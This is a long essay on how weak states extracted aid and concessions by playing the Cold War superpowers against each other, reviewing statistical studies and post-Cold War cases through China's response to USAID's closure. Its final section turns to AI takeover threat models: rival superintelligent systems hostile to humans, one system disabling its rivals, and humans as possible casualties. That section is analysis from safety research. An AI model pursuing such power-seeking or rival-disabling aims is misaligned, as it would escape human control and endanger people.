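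In January 1973 Nixon told President Nguyen Van Thieu of South Vietnam that he would sign a peace agreement with the North even if Thieu refused, and would then cut off aid. Thieu accepted the agreement, which left North Vietnamese troops in his country. He had already received a huge delivery of aircraft and other equipment, and secret promises that America would respond if the North attacked. When the North attacked in 1975, Congress refused the extra military aid that Ford requested.

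Armed groups were even easier to drop. Borghard (2014), in *Friends with Benefits?*, describes how the United States and Iran stopped supporting Kurdish rebels in Iraq in 1975, once Iran had won a border settlement from Baghdad. The Kurds gained no leverage from having several sponsors, because the sponsors were working together. But American aid to UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, quadrupled in the late 1980s while its leader, Jonas Savimbi, obstructed American diplomacy. Borghard blames the secrecy of the aid programme, which political leaders had handed to agencies with an interest in keeping it going.

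Rhee, Thieu, Taiwan and Israel all did well when Washington wanted a settlement with their enemy. None of them could veto it for long, but each could delay it or make it embarrassing, so Washington gave them arms, money or promises to get it through. Similarly, Ulbricht got the Berlin Wall as a substitute for the treaty that Khrushchev would not sign. These gains were therefore partly compensation for a loss that the allies' patrons were imposing on them.

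### What the chance of exit added

Jordan, by contrast, was friendly to the West but could still have bought Soviet weapons. In the mid-1960s King Hussein often raised this possibility with American officials. They considered him pro-Western, and arming him complicated their relations with Israel. But according to documents Spindel cites, they felt they had to arm him, or Moscow would conclude that Jordan could be won over. Hussein's threat to buy Soviet arms brought him weapons that loyalty alone probably would not have.

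Alliance was a better source of leverage than non-alignment for obtaining money and arms. No non-aligned state received nearly as much as the United States spent on South Vietnam, and Pakistan, as an ally, got more aid per head than India. An ally's weakness helped its government survive, and sometimes avoid reforms that might have brought it down, but gave it little leverage for anything else. Relying on weakness could also end in overthrow, as it did for Diem, who was killed in a coup in 1963.

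The possibility of leaving gave the most leverage to governments that wanted to avoid outside interference, such as Tito's and Nasser's. Statistical studies likewise find that neutrals received more unconditional American aid than allies did. Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, argues that fear of losing partners to China, Russia or Iran still stops Washington from attaching conditions to military aid.

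Long suggests that a small state should also consider how far its wishes differ from what the great power is already doing. Castro, Zia and Ulbricht asked for more of something their patrons already wanted, so they could get it without threatening to change sides. Sukarno needed Washington to turn against a NATO ally, and he would have been much less likely to succeed if Indonesia had been firmly in the American camp.

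## Statistical studies of aid and superpower rivalry

Historians write about Nasser and Tito partly because both did unusually well, so case histories are a poor guide to what an ordinary poor country could get. Statistical studies can include more ordinary recipients, such as Paraguay and Togo. They also help to separate three claims that people often confuse: that rivalry made the superpowers and their allies spend more on aid in total, that it moved aid towards contested countries, and that aid brought recipients politically closer to the donor. For example, Washington could have moved money from Brazil to India without spending more overall, and India could have accepted it and voted as before at the UN.

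### What the data measure

The American figures come from the "Greenbook", the US government's annual record of its loans and grants. The fullest source for Soviet aid is a series of CIA reports covering about 4,000 projects, which Meyer and Wesseler digitised to test their model of carrots and sticks. By their count, the United States committed $426 billion to non-aligned countries between 1955 and 1985 and the Soviet Union committed $337 billion, both in 2011 dollars. Of the 113 countries that received aid, 72 received it from both superpowers, although some of these, such as Ethiopia, mostly took from one and then the other.

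The CIA's category of non-aligned countries covered nearly all of Africa, Latin America and non-communist Asia. It included American allies such as Pakistan and the NATO members Turkey and Portugal, but left out Yugoslavia. The totals are therefore figures for aid to developing countries.

Aid from the two superpowers averaged about 2.5 per cent of a recipient's GDP a year and more than a tenth of its government's budget. The median was about 1 per cent of GDP.

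The Soviet total is less certain than the American one. Both superpowers' figures are commitments, and countries often drew the money slowly or not at all, as India did with its Soviet loans. Meyer and Wesseler spread each Soviet agreement evenly over five years, which is a guess about when the aid arrived. The value of Soviet weapons is also uncertain, because it is a CIA estimate and Moscow often sold them at a large discount. Most Soviet aid was military from 1973 on, so errors in arms prices affect the total most in those years.

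Meyer and Wesseler measure political alignment using votes in the UN General Assembly. The political scientists Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten had already estimated a position for every member in every year, using resolutions that came up repeatedly to make the years comparable. Meyer and Wesseler convert these positions to their model's scale from 0 to 1.

The measure reflects some well-known shifts in alignment. Chile moved about one standard deviation (the typical spread among countries) away from the United States after the socialist Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970, and moved back after the 1973 coup. Countries one standard deviation closer to the United States were also 38 percentage points more likely to boycott the 1980 Moscow Olympics.

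But voting at the UN took little effort, and a government could offer a superpower much more. Somalia, for example, opened Berbera to the Soviet navy, a concession that UN voting records don't show. Lee (2022), in *Foreign Aid, Development, and US Strategic Interests in the Cold War*, adds that American officials found UN votes a noisy signal. They paid attention to votes on a few Cold War issues, and also looked at whether a country recognised communist China or East Germany and whether it had Soviet advisers or weapons. In 1986 Congress passed a law linking aid to UN votes, but Devpolicy cites a study by Kegley and Hook that found no association between the two.

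### Did rivalry raise total aid?

Boschini and Olofsgård (2007), in *Foreign Aid: An Instrument for Fighting Communism?*, studied 17 Western donors from 1970 to 1997. They found that these governments gave more development aid when the Soviet bloc spent more on its armed forces during the Cold War, but that this connection disappeared in the 1990s. Governments that felt threatened could instead have cut aid to pay for their own armies.

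In their 2005 draft, a 1 per cent rise in Warsaw Pact military spending is associated with a 0.4 to 0.6 per cent rise in a donor's aid in the same year, depending on the control variables. Because aid budgets depend heavily on the previous year's, the coefficients imply that aid would eventually rise by more than 1 per cent if the higher military spending lasted.

The estimated increase varies by donor. It is 0.22 per cent for Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which had a reputation for giving with fewer strategic motives, and the true figure could easily be zero. It is 0.74 per cent for the other twelve donors and 0.92 per cent for the United States alone, although the American estimate is based on only 27 observations.

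Boschini and Olofsgård study 17 donor countries, but Warsaw Pact spending in a given year was the same for all of them, so they have in effect at most twenty Cold War years of evidence. Anything else that changed over those years could explain the result, which is only weakly significant when they allow for shocks that hit all donors at once. Their data also start in 1970, too late to cover the competition over Bhilai and Aswan. *Determinants of donor generosity*, a survey with its own estimates for 22 donors from 1976, also lists Russian military capacity among the influences on aid budgets, but it covers even less of the Cold War.

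These studies examine how donors responded to Soviet military power. They do not estimate how much a Soviet loan to a particular country added to Western aid for that country, which was the subject of Khrushchev's figure of 70 per cent for India. The superpowers' aid totals show no clear sign of simple matching, since American aid fell as a share of the economy over the Cold War, while Soviet military aid rose sharply in the 1970s.

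Rivalry probably increased Western aid budgets, especially those of the donors most worried about security, but nobody has a reliable figure for by how much.

### Did contested countries get more?

Meyer and Wesseler's model predicts that aid should be highest where neither superpower dominates a country's trade. They measure a superpower's trade leverage over a country by estimating how much the country's real consumption would fall if that superpower cut off trade. Mexico depended heavily on American trade and received little American aid. Mali, which traded heavily with the Soviet Union and had almost no economic relations with the United States, also received little. Egypt and Jordan, where both superpowers had some economic influence, were among the biggest recipients.

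In a more systematic test, Meyer and Wesseler averaged combined aid over five-year periods and related it to the difference in the two superpowers' leverage and the square of that difference. A negative coefficient on the square means that aid rises and then falls as the balance of leverage shifts from Moscow to Washington. The coefficient was negative in all four versions of the test and statistically significant in three.

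Two of those three versions compare each country with itself over time, so permanent features such as Egypt's border with Israel cannot explain the pattern. The exact location of the peak is less certain. Most countries depended far more on American than on Soviet trade, and the fitted curves peak on the American side of an even balance. The safest conclusion is that aid declined where one superpower dominated.

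Lee asks a narrower question, closer to bargaining, about which countries received American money with no conditions. Most statistical work on Cold War aid uses data from the 1970s onwards and concludes that the United States rewarded its allies. Lee used old editions of the Greenbook, which, unlike later editions, separately list the PL 480 money that Washington lent back to recipient governments to spend as they liked. Governments repaid so little of this money that the loans worked much like grants.

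Lee classifies the recipients using alliance treaties and 466 hand-coded diplomatic documents in which American officials described where a country stood. Allies and security partners score 1. Neutral countries that officials thought safe from communist influence, such as Austria, score 2. "Swing states" open to influence from both sides, such as Egypt and India, score 3. Lee excludes the Soviet Union's allies, which leaves 1,067 country-years between 1955 and 1970, of which 884 have enough data for the main estimates.

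On average, unconditional loans made up only 5.3 per cent of American economic aid to a country. The table gives Lee's estimates of how this share varied with alignment.

| Comparison | Difference in share, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Each step away from the United States on the scale | +8.9 | 3.6 |
| Swing states compared with all other recipients | +16.6 | 6.0 |
| All neutrals compared with allies and security partners | +4.5 | 2.4 |
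| Formal treaty allies compared with all others | −7.9 | 3.4 |

When Lee analyzes the two groups of neutrals separately, he finds that only the swing states, which might plausibly have turned to Moscow, got looser terms than allies. The safe neutrals did no better than allies, so neutrality alone seems to have brought no advantage. This is the best statistical evidence that being able to turn to Moscow helped governments avoid conditions.

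Lee argues that allies were already anti-communist and Washington wanted them to grow strong enough to resist communism, so it specified how they should use the money, whereas with a swing state it was mainly trying to please the government. It may also have mattered that PL 480 money could go to common defence, which suited allies much better than neutrals.

Lee's results are about the form of aid and do not show that swing states received more of it. The relationship between alignment and the absolute amount of unconditional loans is too imprecisely estimated to be sure of. When Lee measures alignment with UN votes instead of diplomatic documents and compares each country with itself over time, the relationship disappears. This may weaken the finding, though the documents seem the better measure here because American officials decided how to give the money and would have acted on their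 own view of a country. A bigger worry is that one person coded every document.

Sarah Bermeo found that Cold War donors favoured strategically important countries, as well as poorer countries and trading partners, according to *Strategic Motivations of Foreign Aid in a Changing World* (Chicago Policy Review, 2018). In their published article, however, Boschini and Olofsgård found that the end of the Cold War had no robust effect on which countries received aid, although their earlier draft had suggested one.

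### Did aid buy alignment?

In Meyer and Wesseler's raw data, countries voted more like the United States in years when they received more American aid and less like it when they received more Soviet aid. This correlation could be misleading. Washington might have given aid to reward governments that had just moved towards it, which would make aid look more effective than it was. It might also have given the most aid to countries that were moving away, which would make aid look useless even if it had slowed their move.

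Meyer and Wesseler look for changes in aid that had nothing to do with the recipient's own politics. Suppose Bolivia has historically received 10 per cent of American aid to Latin America and Costa Rica 1 per cent. If Washington then spends $100 million more in the rest of the region, Bolivia should receive roughly $10 million more and Costa Rica $1 million. If aid influences votes, Bolivia's should move further toward the American position than Costa Rica's. Economists call the predicted increase in aid an instrumental variable. Meyer and Wesseler build one for each superpower, using five world regions and excluding each country's own aid from its regional total.

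For trade leverage, they use the cost of air freight, which fell by a factor of almost ten between 1955 and 1990. Cheaper air freight helped countries with long, roundabout sea routes to a superpower more than it helped countries with direct ones.

The method depends on regional aid changing for reasons inside Washington or Moscow. One of the largest changes in the data came from the Alliance for Progress, Kennedy's aid programme for Latin America, which Lee describes as a response to tensions after the Cuban revolution. If the revolution also changed how other Latin American governments voted, the method would wrongly attribute some of that change to aid. Meyer and Wesseler found that a region's political alignment did not predict how much aid it received the following year, but with only five regions, their check could easily miss such a relationship.

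They estimate that doubling a superpower's aid moves a country towards that superpower by only about 2.5 per cent of a standard deviation, enough to take a country in the middle of the ranking past 1 per cent of the others. The table compares this with some larger shifts, measured in the log odds of alignment with the United States, the scale their model uses. The figures for the Aswan Dam and the Chilean coup are calculated from percentages they report.

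| Change | Effect on log odds |
|---|---|
| Doubling American aid | +0.02 |
| Doubling Soviet aid | −0.024 |
| Soviet money for the Aswan Dam | about −0.01 |
| Egypt's whole shift towards Moscow in the late 1950s | about −0.5 |
| Increase in American aid to Egypt after Camp David | about +0.05 |
| Egypt's whole shift towards Washington in the late 1970s | about +0.5 |
| Chilean coup of 1973 | about +1 |
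| Distance from a neutral country to the average NATO member | +1.7 |

The Aswan High Dam explains only about 2 per cent of Egypt's move towards Moscow, because it raised Soviet aid to Egypt by just 25 to 40 per cent. Meyer and Wesseler suggest that the dam may instead have stopped Egypt from drifting back towards the United States, since Egypt's alignment with Moscow stopped growing after 1960. However, Nasser also had his own reasons for not moving back. American aid rose more than fivefold after Camp David and explains about 10 per cent of Egypt's later shift towards the United States. This small share is consistent with Sadat having changed sides before the aid rose.

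The estimate for American aid is also uncertain. Its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the reported effect to nearly twice as much. The Soviet estimate depends partly on the number of years over which Meyer and Wesseler spread Soviet agreements. If they use three years instead of five, the estimated effect grows by more than half.

In the model, every doubling of aid also has the same effect, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. By Meyer and Wesseler's main coefficient, moving an evenly balanced country from 0.50 to 0.51 would take about four times as much American aid, and moving it to 0.55 about 1,300 times as much. They put the cost of the larger move at just over $2.5 billion for a country with average aid, which is hard to reconcile with that coefficient. By either calculation, extra aid quickly became very poor value.

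As a separate check, Meyer and Wesseler use President Carter's cuts to military aid to Latin America, which he reduced by more than three-quarters after taking office in 1977. They compare countries that had relied heavily on this aid, such as Bolivia and Uruguay, with countries that had received little, such as Mexico and Brazil. The two groups had followed parallel trends before Carter's election. Afterwards, total aid to the heavily reliant countries fell by about 60 per cent, and they moved away from the United States by about 0.05 in log odds.

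That implies an effect two to three times as large as the main estimate, though still small. Meyer and Wesseler think military aid may work better. But Carter was also criticising these governments over human rights, and a military ruler in Uruguay had reason to resent the criticism as well as the lost money.

Trade leverage seems to have mattered more than aid. If American sanctions could cut a country's consumption by one more percentage point, the effect on its alignment would be about the same as that of multiplying its American aid by 150. But a superpower could not easily create that much dependence, and the estimate is only weakly significant.

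Two votes in the General Assembly fit the finding that aid won donors little support. In 1980 many countries that received large amounts of Soviet aid voted to condemn the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1975 many recipients of American aid voted with the Warsaw Pact for a resolution calling Zionism a form of racism.

### Why pay so much for so little?

Meyer and Wesseler argue that each superpower placed a very high value on alignment. They estimate that in the early 1960s, moving India all the way from the Soviet side to the American side was worth nearly 16 per cent of American GDP to the United States. Winning all the non-aligned countries was worth 20 to 40 per cent of American GDP to each superpower in most years. By these estimates, American aid produced net political benefits of about five times its cost, and the ratio for Soviet aid was almost as high.

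But Meyer and Wesseler infer these values from the spending itself, and the ratio of five comes mostly from that step and from the point of comparison. If aid rises from a low level c₀ to its actual level c, alignment increases by roughly βa(1 − a) log(c/c₀). The value that would justify the spending is c divided by βa(1 − a). Multiplying these gives a benefit of c log(c/c₀), and both the effectiveness of aid and the country's alignment drop out. Subtracting the cost, c − c₀, and then dividing by it leaves

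net benefit / cost = log(c/c₀) / (1 − c₀/c) − 1

Meyer and Wesseler compare actual aid with a baseline of $100,000. For the median recipient, actual aid was about 200 times that, so the formula gives a ratio of 4.3 before using any evidence about votes. If one asks instead what the last half of the aid achieved, c is twice c₀ and the ratio falls to about 0.4. (The formula ignores the rival's response, which makes only a modest difference.)

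Competition between the superpowers is a simpler explanation for much of the spending. If both had halved their aid, the American cut would have moved a country about 0.02 towards Moscow and the Soviet cut would have moved it 0.024 back towards Washington. Together the superpowers would have saved about $380 billion in 2011 dollars with almost no effect on votes, but neither could count on the other to cut its aid too.

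The aid also cost the superpowers less than its face value. Washington, for example, sent Yugoslavia surplus crops and old weapons, and historians of Soviet aid likewise point to Moscow's overproduction of weapons. Meyer and Wesseler's results give this some support. In their raw correlations, Soviet economic aid is more closely related to alignment than Soviet military aid, yet Moscow increasingly sent weapons. If Moscow had chosen its aid purely on the basis of UN votes, it would presumably have sent more economic aid, such as factories.

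Votes probably weren't the main aim of aid. A superpower might pay to use a port, to keep its rival out of one, or to prevent a friendly government from falling. By Meyer and Wesseler's figures, the coup in Chile changed the country's alignment as much as fifty doublings of American aid would have. Aid that helped prevent even one such change of government could have been worth a great deal to the donor, but these changes are too rare for an average over thousands of country-years to reveal much about them.

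Governments were willing to take aid from both sides partly because most could keep the money without voting very differently.

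## What happened to leverage when the rivalry eased and ended

The rivalry eased in the 1970s and ended after 1985, so we can compare the same governments before and after. This comparison can show what a government lost when one superpower stopped competing for it, which averages over thirty years cannot. In the auction model, a patron pays less once its rival loses interest. In Meyer and Wesseler's model, it pays much the same until it stops caring about the country itself.

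### What détente left alone

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement of "Basic Principles" in Moscow, accepting that seeking "unilateral advantage" over each other was incompatible with good relations. The statement named no countries and set no limits on aid or arms, and Soviet leaders made clear that they would keep supporting national liberation movements. In June 1973 the two governments also promised to consult urgently if any conflict threatened to cause nuclear war. That October, Moscow learned a few days in advance that Egypt and Syria would attack Israel. It flew Soviet families home but did not warn Washington.

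Talks on arms sales that began in December 1977 were the closest the superpowers came to agreeing not to compete. Each side was willing to stop competing mainly in regions where it had little interest in doing so. The Americans wanted to start with Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, where they sold fairly little. The Soviets wanted to add East Asia and the Persian Gulf, where the Americans were arming South Korea and Iran. The White House refused to discuss those regions, and the talks collapsed a year after they began.

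Détente therefore affected clients unevenly. It hurt Egypt in 1971 and 1972, when Moscow was slow to arm Sadat for a war, and it had already reduced Afghanistan's leverage. But it is hard to blame détente for the decline in American economic aid, which began in the mid-1960s as Congress tired of the aid programme and of the Vietnam War. The Senate voted down the foreign aid bill in October 1971, seven months before Nixon went to Moscow. In 1974, at the height of détente and less than three years after India signed its treaty with Moscow, Washington wrote off about $2 billion in rupees that India owed, largely for PL 480 wheat. The write-off cost the United States less than that sum, because it could never have spent so many rupees.

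Soviet arms deliveries grew even as the rivalry eased. After oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, Libya, Iraq and Algeria could pay for weapons in hard currency, which Moscow needed to buy Western grain and machinery. Soviet factories also made more tanks than the army could use, and by the mid-1970s Moscow had the aircraft and ships to supply a war in Angola or Ethiopia. Foreign orders for American weapons rose too, from about $1 billion in 1970 to over $10 billion by the middle of the decade. A Libyan order paid for in dollars was a commercial sale, so the growth in deliveries is poor evidence that weak states were bargaining better.

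Where the superpowers actually held back during détente, their clients lost leverage, as the auction model predicts. But the superpowers held back in so few places that détente is a weaker test of the model than it first appears.

### Gorbachev cuts his losses

After Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, the Soviet Union kept sending weapons to its clients Ethiopia, Angola and Nicaragua for several years. But the price of oil, the main Soviet export, roughly halved in 1986, and Gorbachev wanted arms agreements with Washington more than he wanted allies in Africa. In February 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and that December Cuba agreed to withdraw its army from Angola. In March 1990 the Soviet press published a list of what foreign governments owed, including 15.5 billion roubles from Cuba and nearly 3 billion from Ethiopia. The list displeased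 readers who were queuing for soap.

Ethiopia's Mengistu Haile Mariam was among the first leaders to lose leverage as the rivalry eased. Moscow urged him to negotiate with the rebels in Eritrea and Tigray, and told him that it would not renew their arms agreement. He looked for other things to offer in exchange for support. In 1989 he restored relations with Israel, which wanted Ethiopia's Jews to be free to emigrate and supplied some weapons. In March 1990 he dropped Marxism-Leninism, and later that year Ethiopia, then on the UN Security Council, voted with the United States against Iraq. None of this replaced the Soviet supplies. Mengistu fled in May 1991, a week before the rebels took Addis Ababa.

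In April 1988 Siad Barre of Somalia and Mengistu of Ethiopia agreed to stop supporting each other's rebels. The Somali rebels, about to lose their bases in Ethiopia, attacked cities in northern Somalia. Siad's forces bombed Hargeisa and killed tens of thousands of civilians. The United States stopped sending weapons, and by 1989 Congress was blocking most economic aid as well. Ten years earlier, someone in Washington would at least have argued for continuing the aid because the Soviets might return to the port of Berbera. Siad fled his capital in January 1991, three weeks after American helicopters evacuated the embassy.

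The loss of a patron doesn't fully explain either collapse. Both armies had been losing to rebels for years, partly because both rulers had relied on foreign weapons instead of seeking political settlements.

Cuba, by comparison, lost far more, but its government survived. Moscow had been buying Cuban sugar above the world price and selling Cuba cheap oil, a subsidy usually estimated at $4 billion or more a year. In September 1991 Gorbachev, appearing with the American secretary of state, announced that he would withdraw the Soviet brigade from the island. He had not consulted Castro. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third between 1989 and 1993, and in 1992 Congress tightened the American embargo. Castro had no leverage because he had nobody else to turn to and Washington wanted nothing from him except his departure. But he faced no armed rebellion, and his army stayed loyal.

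### Donors ask for reforms

Kenya had let the American navy use Mombasa since 1980, and President Daniel arap Moi ran a one-party state without much complaint from Washington. In November 1991 Kenya's donors, meeting in Paris, put off new aid, usually estimated at about $350 million, for six months and asked for political as well as economic reform. Within about two weeks Kenya had legalised opposition parties. Kenyans had been demonstrating for this since 1990, and many had been killed, so the donors were adding to domestic pressure. Moi then won the election of December 1992 with some 36 per cent of the vote, because his opponents had split.

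Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire conceded less, even though donors could now carry out their threats to cut aid. He had helped the CIA supply rebels in Angola, and in June 1989 he was the first African president to visit George H. W. Bush's White House. In 1990 Belgium suspended aid after soldiers killed students at Lubumbashi, and Congress ended most direct American aid that autumn. Mobutu allowed other parties but kept control of the army and the central bank. He lived off diamonds and newly printed money until an invasion from Rwanda helped drive him out in 1997.

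Warren Zimmermann, who became American ambassador to Yugoslavia in 1989, told its leaders that the country had lost its Cold War geopolitical importance and that Washington would now pay more attention to human rights. The federal prime minister, Ante Marković, went to Washington that October for help with an economic reform programme and got little. Forty years earlier, Acheson had dropped liberalisation as a condition because it might bring Tito down. By 1989 the federation was much closer to collapse, but its collapse no longer risked bringing Soviet troops to the Adriatic.

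Weakness gave South Vietnam and East Germany leverage because their patrons feared that a rival would gain if they collapsed. Once no rival stood to gain from a collapse, weakness gave weak states much less leverage, which suggests that it is not a source of leverage in itself.

### What Egypt had to sell in 1990

Egypt won substantial debt relief as the rivalry was ending. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, President Hosni Mubarak helped win an Arab League vote to send troops and contributed about 35,000 Egyptian soldiers. The United States wrote off nearly $7 billion of Egypt's military debt, and Gulf governments cancelled a similar amount of debt. In May 1991 the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, agreed to halve about $20 billion more in stages, as long as Egypt followed a programme agreed with the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

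Mubarak had leverage in the 1991 Gulf War without a Soviet offer. The United States wanted Arab soldiers beside its own so that the war would not look like a Western attack on an Arab country, and Egypt was the largest Arab state. Mubarak could have kept his troops at home, as Jordan did. Egypt received large debt relief for joining, but this was a reward for a single service, and the Paris Club's share came with economic conditions that Nasser would have rejected.

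Yemen, by contrast, used its seat on the Security Council to vote against authorising force against Iraq in November 1990. An American official told its ambassador that this would be the most expensive "no" vote he had ever cast, and Washington soon cut nearly all of a $70 million aid programme. During the Cold War, recipients of American aid had voted against Washington year after year with little penalty.

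Similar bargains followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Collins's *The Global Strategic Effects of South-South Foreign Aid* reports that the United States increased its aid to Djibouti tenfold and obtained a base there. Kyrgyzstan came closer to the Cold War practice of bargaining with both powers. In February 2009 it announced that it would close an American air base, on the day Russia promised it about $2 billion in loans and aid. That summer it let the Americans stay under a different name, for a rent of $60 million a year instead of about $17 million. Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, but its strong interest in Kyrgyzstan was enough to raise the rent.

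### Did conditions work better?

After the Cold War, American aid spending fell by half in real terms, but Collins argues that it became a more effective tool because recipients could no longer turn to a rival donor. Two statistical studies support a version of this claim.

In *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, Dunning (2004) reexamined an earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa that had found a small positive link between aid and democracy from 1975 to 1997. Dunning split the period at 1987, when Moscow was beginning to lose interest in the continent, and found the link only in the later years. On this account, Western threats to cut off aid to undemocratic governments became believable only when Moscow stopped competing for them.

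Bearce and Tirone (2010), in *Foreign Aid Effectiveness and the Strategic Goals of Donor Governments*, applied the same reasoning to economic policy. They compared the years before and after 1990 and found that aid was associated with economic reform and faster growth only in the later period.

However, a break around 1990 has many possible causes. Mkandawire (2010) lists three reasons why African governments became supplicants, and the end of the Cold War is only one. Their export prices had also collapsed relative to import prices, leaving them with debts they could not pay, and private lenders had withdrawn after Mexico's debt crisis in the early 1980s. These two pressures began before the Cold War ended. The IMF and World Bank were demanding devaluations and spending cuts across Africa from the early 1980s, while Reagan was still arming anti-communist rebels. A government with no foreign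 currency had to accept much of this even if Moscow was interested in it, because Moscow was unlikely to pay for its imports.

Debt explains the economic conditions donors set better than the political ones, though. Kenya was in debt throughout the 1980s, but its donors did not suspend aid over one-party rule until 1991. Donors had also changed what they wanted. The revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe made democracy look achievable and encouraged African protesters. Comparing the two periods therefore cannot show whether donors had already wanted elections and finally dared to insist on them, or had only just started to care about them.

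Comparing countries within the later period helps a little. *Aid Is Not Oil* (Bermeo 2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, found that on average aid hindered democratic change only during the Cold War, but that strategically important dictatorships could still use it to resist change afterwards. This fits Egypt and suggests that how much a donor needs the recipient matters more than the date. Stone (2010) is harder to reconcile with Bearce and Tirone. It found that aid from the United States, France, Britain, Germany, Japan and the European Union from 1990 to 2001 did most for growth when donors gave it for security reasons to countries with capable institutions. If strategic motives make aid ineffective because recipients don't believe the conditions, this aid should have done less for growth, though capable governments may not need conditions to spend money well.

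Dunning's mechanism is probably right for political conditions, and the Kenyan timing supports it. The size of the effect is much less certain. For economic policy, the debt crisis may have mattered at least as much as the Soviet withdrawal.

### A new rival donor

China began lending heavily abroad in the 2000s, and several governments soon used its money to avoid Western conditions. Collins describes three cases. In 2004, when the IMF wanted Angola to publish more about its oil income, China provided $2 billion without asking for such reforms. While Cambodia was discussing roughly $600 million with Western donors who wanted better governance, China offered about the same sum without that demand. After the Thai coup of 2006, the United States said it would withdraw $29 million, and China responded with $49 million for the new military government.

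Collins nevertheless concludes that newer donors weakened American influence far less than the Soviet Union had. The study also covers Venezuela, whose aid depended on the price of oil. Press reports tended to count commercial loans and investments as aid. Of $75 billion in Chinese assistance to Africa between 2000 and 2011, only about $16 billion was aid by the usual definition. A loan at market rates gives a borrower less leverage, because it is a much less attractive alternative to a Western grant than a Soviet loan at 2.5 per cent was. Angola also had oil to offer, and many poor countries had nothing comparable.

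In July 2025 the United States closed USAID, which gave researchers an unusual chance to see how one donor reacts when the other withdraws. Meyer and Wesseler predicted that China would reduce its aid to most countries, although many commentators expected it to replace the American aid. Using data on aid and alignment from 2015 to 2019, they simulated a cut in American aid to five cents per person in each country. They held each country's own leanings and its value to China fixed, and calculated China's best response using Cold War estimates of how well aid works.

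The result follows from the term a(1 − a), which makes aid most worthwhile in evenly balanced countries. On average, the closure moves a country about 0.035 towards China on the scale from 0 to 1. If a country starts at 0.30, on China's side, it moves to 0.265, a(1 − a) falls from 0.210 to 0.195, and China gives it about 7 per cent less aid. A country that starts at 0.70, on the American side, moves to 0.665 and becomes more contested, so China gives it about 6 per cent more. Most poor countries start on China's side. In the model, Chinese aid to Burundi falls by 13 per cent, and Burundi also loses American aid worth about 2 per cent of its GDP. Liberia, Albania and Colombia are among the exceptions, and Chinese aid to Liberia rises by 10 per cent.

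### What China did in 2025 and 2026

China did not fill the gap left by USAID. None of the ten experts interviewed for *After USAID exit, China hasn't moved to fill Asia’s funding gap* (Root, 2025) could name a project in Asia where Chinese money had directly replaced USAID's. The main exception to China's caution was its response to the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, when it sent rescue teams and $137 million. Rothschild (2026) reported in *China Views U.S. Foreign Aid Retrenchment as a ‘Historic Opportunity’* that the aid budgets of China's two main aid bodies had levelled off. One of them, the China International Development Cooperation Agency (CIDCA), maintains in *China prioritizes development, maintains consistent foreign aid policies* (2026) that the country is committed to putting in more resources.

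China could hardly have replaced USAID even if it had wanted to. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) puts Chinese aid at an average of $5.7 billion a year since 2000, less than half of what USAID spent on health alone in 2023. USAID had more than 10,000 staff, while China's aid agency had about 100 in 2021. The Center for Global Development counts only the part of each country's aid that amounts to a gift, and estimates $5–8 billion for China and roughly $63 billion for the United States. China is the world's largest official creditor, according to EBA (2026), a Swedish government committee on aid, but most of what it provides has to be repaid.

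These facts are consistent with Meyer and Wesseler's prediction but are weak evidence for it. China publishes so little that a flat budget is hard to distinguish from a cut of 5 or 10 per cent, and a slowing economy would have restrained spending anyway. A better test is whether Liberia and Colombia gain while Burundi loses, but nobody has yet published the figures to settle it. Tajikistan shows how misleading a single case could be. Shares reported in Yerzemin's *China drastically scales back humanitarian aid to Tajikistan* imply that Chinese humanitarian aid to the country roughly halved in 2025. American humanitarian aid there fell only from $17 million to $15 million, so China was hardly responding to an American departure.

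Some African governments have still turned down American aid. Guancha (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news site, reported that the United States now negotiates health aid country by country, and that Zambia and Zimbabwe refused its terms because they did not want to share medical data. It also described new Chinese grants for HIV programmes in Zimbabwe and three other countries. But South Africa, where about 8 million people live with HIV, received only $3.49 million, and there is no sign that Zambia or Zimbabwe used a Chinese offer to bargain for better American terms. They seem to have decided that the aid was not worth accepting those terms.

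Trade with China protects weak states more than Soviet trade did. By Meyer and Wesseler's measure, losing trade with China would already hurt most countries more than losing trade with the United States, which was rarely true of Soviet trade. They calculate that if Washington used threats to make up for closing USAID, it would need 20 to 100 per cent more economic leverage in Latin America, and more than twenty times as much in East Africa and the Middle East.

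Even in Latin America, American threats can fail. In the summer of 2025 President Trump put a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods and demanded an end to the trial of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil could hold out because it sold more than twice as much to China as to the United States. Its supreme court convicted Bolsonaro in September. Two months later Trump lifted the extra tariff on coffee and beef, probably more because of American shoppers' complaints about prices than because of China.

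## Could humans bargain between rival AI systems

Some writers on AI safety hope that people could one day bargain between rival AI systems, as Tito and Nasser did between the superpowers. They imagine several systems much more powerful than any government, with goals hostile or indifferent to ours. If these systems competed, people might survive, or keep some control over their own affairs, by supporting one against another. No such systems exist yet, so this is an argument by analogy, and the only direct evidence is some game theory, a few imagined scenarios and experiments on much weaker models.

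In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a world with several superintelligent systems would probably be safer than one with a single system. If each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single winner probably won't share them, but about a tenth of a large number of systems would. (Systems built in similar ways might all fail to share human values, which would weaken this argument.) They add that even if most of the systems were hostile, humanity might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states often do. But they accept that people could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between the systems.

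### Would the rivals stay evenly matched?

The rivals would not have to be equal. In the auction model, a weaker bidder can still push its rival to offer more, as long as it survives and can deliver what it promises. The Soviet Union was always poorer than the United States, but Washington could not destroy it without risking its own destruction.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether a second AI system would last. The first system to become powerful enough prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rivals. The second prepares a defence once it reaches the same stage. The first system ends up alone if

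attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second system is behind. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15. The second system is ready on day 18 and survives. If the lag is 28 days, it is ready on day 31, a day too late.

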